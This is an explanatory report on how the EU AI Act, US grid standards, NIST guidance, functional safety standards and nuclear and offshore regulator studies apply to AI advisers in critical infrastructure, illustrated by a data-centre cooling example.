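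The Act's introduction gives fire alarm control in cloud computing centres as an example of a safety component. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, infrastructure can function without such components, but their failure might directly endanger it, and therefore people and property.

### When an adviser counts as a safety component

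The Omnibus rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A separate clause excludes AI used only for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience, where safety isn't involved, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

It is unclear whether the definition covers the adviser that recommends putting chiller 3 on standby. Its vendor sells it to save energy, which suggests that it falls outside the definition. But bad advice could overheat the servers, which are property. The definition mentions danger to property and the exception doesn't, so lawyers could argue either way about an adviser that can damage only equipment.

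The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is meant to help with such cases. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, two months before the Omnibus became law. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes a narrow high-risk category. The operator must be a "critical entity", which a national government designates under a separate EU law, and the system must directly protect the infrastructure. The same product could therefore be high-risk in one data centre and not in another. An operator doesn't have to tell the vendor about its designation, but when buying a product it can ask for one that meets the high-risk rules.

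Under the European Commission's draft, adding human oversight also doesn't change whether a system is high-risk. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and human oversight is a duty that comes with being high-risk. A vendor can't avoid the rules by splitting a product either. If an optimiser chooses an action and a language model presents it, the Commission would assess the two together.

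The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* are less consistent. They class AI that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not when it flags the anomalies for an operator to check. The second example seems to rely on the human check that the draft treats as irrelevant.

Another system on the "not high-risk" list warns a grid control room of coming outages. The European Commission reasons that a false warning does not cause an outage. However, operators may respond to one by switching loads, which carries its own risks. The Commission also leaves out the opposite error, in which the system misses a real problem and operators who have come to rely on it do nothing.

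For an example hall run by a critical entity in the EU, the likely answers are:

| AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm control | Yes | The Act names it |
| Advice to put chiller 3 on standby | Probably not | Its purpose is to save energy, and conventional controls protect the hall |
| Prediction of generator faults | Unclear | The draft excludes one maintenance tool for gas pipelines, but includes AI that detects maintenance needs critical to physical integrity |
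| Procedure for isolating UPS A | Unclear | Its purpose is to write a document, but a missing step could kill someone |

The third and fourth rows are a weakness in the draft because they cover the advice with the most serious consequences. An operator who is unsure can ask for the high-risk evidence anyway.

### The evidence due from December 2027

The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* places the duties for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 27 of the Act, and says the Omnibus left the core requirements unchanged. Five of them correspond closely to the evidence for chiller 3:

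| Subject | What the vendor must provide | What this could mean for the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A continuing process to find and reduce foreseeable risks, with tests against thresholds set in advance | Tests with chiller trips, faulty meters and staff who accept advice unchecked |
| Data | Training and test data that is relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | Records from summer as well as winter, with calibrated thermometers |
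| Records | Automatic logs throughout the system's life | The load figure behind each recommendation |
| Human oversight | A design that lets people understand the output, stay aware of automation bias, reject advice and stop the system | A screen that shows the inputs and makes refusal as easy as acceptance |
| Accuracy | An appropriate level of accuracy, stated in the instructions | An error rate for each season, with the number of tests |

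The operator must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must make sure that any input data it controls suits the purpose, so it is responsible for a biased return thermometer. It must keep the logs for at least six months, but that minimum is too short for cooling advice, because by March the operator could have deleted the previous summer's records.

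The Act lets the vendor set most of the numbers, including the thresholds to test against and the appropriate level of accuracy. The vendor also checks its own compliance. According to the European Parliament and Council, biometric systems are the only stand-alone use listed as high-risk in the Act that currently involves an outside assessment body.

Harmonised standards are supposed to make these duties more specific. A vendor that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, which covers how AI vendors manage quality, in October 2026. The rest were still in development.

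Older products may never have to meet the requirements. If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of an adviser in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design after 2 December without the high-risk evidence. The duties begin only when the design changes significantly, although McCann FitzGerald notes that systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If retraining a model counts as a significant change, vendors have a reason to leave outdated models alone, but if it doesn't, retraining could completely change an adviser's behaviour without creating any new legal duty.

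AI built into a chiller as a safety component of the machine would be regulated differently, because the Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's general requirements. It requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Operators must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whatever the system's risk category, though under the Omnibus they needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A short lecture might satisfy the law without making technicians any better at rejecting wrong advice.

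### Grid rules and NIST's planned profile

In the United States, NERC's reliability standards are binding on the companies that run the high-voltage grid. They apply to an AI tool through the job it does and the computer it runs on:

- Certified operators must staff the control room, and an AI tool can't take their place.
- Transmission operators must make sure that someone assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. They also need a procedure for dealing with poor data and for showing operators its quality.
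- The cybersecurity standards cover any computer whose loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. For the more important control systems, companies must authorise and record software changes and check that security still works afterwards.

Updating an AI adviser on such a computer would probably count as a software change. But the check for such changes is about security, so a company could pass it with a model that gives worse advice than the old one. These standards have also generally not applied to data centres that only buy electricity.

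NIST, the US government's standards institute, is working on guidance that would cover advice more directly. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note dated 7 April, proposes a profile that applies NIST's voluntary AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. The profile would help operators choose ways to manage risk and then explain their needs to developers and suppliers.

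Three of the note's examples resemble the systems in the example hall. One is a digital twin that manages several data centres through an emergency without overloading the local utility. That would be useful after a mass disconnection like the one in July 2024.

Another example is plant monitoring that watches for changes outside its "verified regions of validity". The tested range for the example hall's model is one such region. The third is an optimiser that degrades gracefully, losing functions in a controlled way when conditions get worse, and alerts its supervisors. If the return thermometer failed, the chiller adviser could stop recommending standby but continue to rank alarms.

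Sheh and Stanley don't say how to verify such a region, or how much performance a system may lose before someone switches it off. In their note, they announce the work and ask for contributions, including examples of gaps in existing guidance. In June 2026 the project page, NIST's *Concept Note*, had the note and a mailing list but no draft of the profile.

### Functional safety standards

Engineers already have a standard with numbers in it. IEC 61508 covers safety functions that rely on electrical or programmable equipment, such as a control that shuts a valve when pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that the plant rarely needs, each level limits the average probability that it fails when called on. The rule of three gives a rough idea of how many clean tests would support each limit:

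| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure when needed | Clean tests for the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

The 5% bound from chiller 3's sixty clean starts is within the range for level 1. The tests alone wouldn't be enough for that level, because IEC 61508 also sets requirements for how engineers specify, design and check the equipment and its software.

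Those requirements are difficult for a trained model to meet because its behaviour comes from data, not a written specification. The 2010 edition hardly covers AI, but its software part lists using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, describes methods but sets no requirements. It classifies AI partly by its role: the AI may be part of a safety function, help engineers develop one, affect one indirectly, or be separate enough to have no effect. It also considers whether existing safety standards can cover the technology fully, only with extra measures, or not at all. In 2025 the committees were still drafting a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to include requirements.

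The simplest option under this approach is to keep safety functions outside the AI, as the example hall does with the controller that starts chiller 3. Engineers can then assess the controller with the usual methods, however complicated the AI is.

The adviser still has an indirect effect on safety, even if it runs on separate hardware and can't change the controller. With chiller 3 sometimes on standby, the hall needs the automatic start about once every two years, whereas it would never need one if all three chillers always ran. The engineers have to include that extra demand in their assessment.

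### Studies for nuclear and petroleum regulators

Regulators of more dangerous facilities have paid for studies of this problem. Adelard's report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) follows several years of work. In 2023 ONR supported a trial in which researchers wrote sample safety cases for AI systems, and in September 2024 it published a joint paper on AI with its Canadian and American counterparts.

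Adelard starts from the lack of a specification for the AI's advice. Testers can check "start chiller 3 within ten seconds of a trip" with a stopwatch, but "recommend standby when it is safe" doesn't define the right answer in each case. They also can't follow how the model reached its answer, which makes it hard to list what could go wrong. Adelard therefore recommends analysing the hazards of the whole system, including its operators, before those of the AI component.

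Markussen and colleagues, who wrote for Norway's offshore regulator, begin with barriers. Norwegian rules assume that any component can fail and require independent barriers to stop a failure from becoming an accident. The report's examples all have equivalents in the example hall:

| Barrier | In the example hall |
|---|---|
| Human override | A technician refuses the advice or restarts chiller 3 |
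| Independent control function | The conventional controller starts chiller 3 |
| Independent safety function | A separate thermometer triggers full cooling |
| Operational restriction | No standby above 800 kW |

A barrier works only if something detects the danger without relying on the software that caused it. Markussen and colleagues doubt that people can always detect it. Operators need time and a deep understanding of the process. In most cases, the researchers consider understanding the process more important than understanding how the AI works. Small deviations are hard to notice even with that time and knowledge, so they want the industry to look into automatic detection.

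Markussen and colleagues don't expect AI in offshore safety functions in the near future, because the existing standards would require too much proof. The requirements are less strict for control functions, since a separate safety function can step in if they fail, and lighter still for systems that affect only production. An operator who copied this approach would demand strong evidence for advice about UPS A, where a technician could die, and much less for advice that could only interrupt service. But Markussen and colleagues also point out that Europe now depends on Norwegian gas, so an interruption can be serious even if nobody is hurt on the platform. An interruption at a data centre that runs a hospital's records can also be serious even if nobody on site is hurt.

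Both studies rely on the arrangement around the AI for safety, but neither is binding. They also differ from the Commission's draft in how they treat advice. Markussen and colleagues count advisory systems as safety-related, because wrong information can lead to a wrong decision and then an accident. The draft excludes many systems that only inform an operator. This spares vendors of simple tools a lot of paperwork, but the Norwegian approach better fits the experimental evidence that people often follow wrong advice.

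### Should rules fix an error rate for advice?

Neither the AI Act nor NIST's concept note specifies how often an AI adviser may be wrong, how many seeded errors a technician should catch, or how long a trial in shadow mode should last.

There is a good case for setting a common numerical limit on error rates. If each vendor chooses its own threshold, a product with a 2% error rate can pass a test that its maker designed for it. A common limit would let buyers compare products and give inspectors something to enforce. IEC 61508 shows that an industry can agree on numerical targets for very different kinds of plant.

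The main objection to a single limit on error rate is that the rate depends on what the vendor counts. Suppose an adviser makes 300 recommendations about spare chillers and gets six wrong, an error rate of 2%. If the vendor adds 2,700 trivial setpoint recommendations, all correct, the rate falls to 0.2% and the hall is no safer. A single limit would also give a needless half-degree change the same weight as a missing lockout step. The targets in IEC 61508 avoid this problem because each applies to one defined function, which either works when needed or doesn't.

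A regulator could instead limit how often the whole arrangement may cause harm. Suppose the rule allowed one overheating in 100 years. With the automatic start needed 0.46 times a year (23% of two trips), and assuming that the advice itself is right, chiller 3 could fail to start at most

$$\frac{0.01}{0.46}\approx2.2\%$$

of the time. By the rule of three, about 140 clean starts would support that figure. The operator could collect them in under three years with one test a week, and could use the results whichever adviser it bought. It would need separate evidence for the assumption that the advice is right, and the regulator would have to allow part of the one-in-100-year limit for the times when it isn't.
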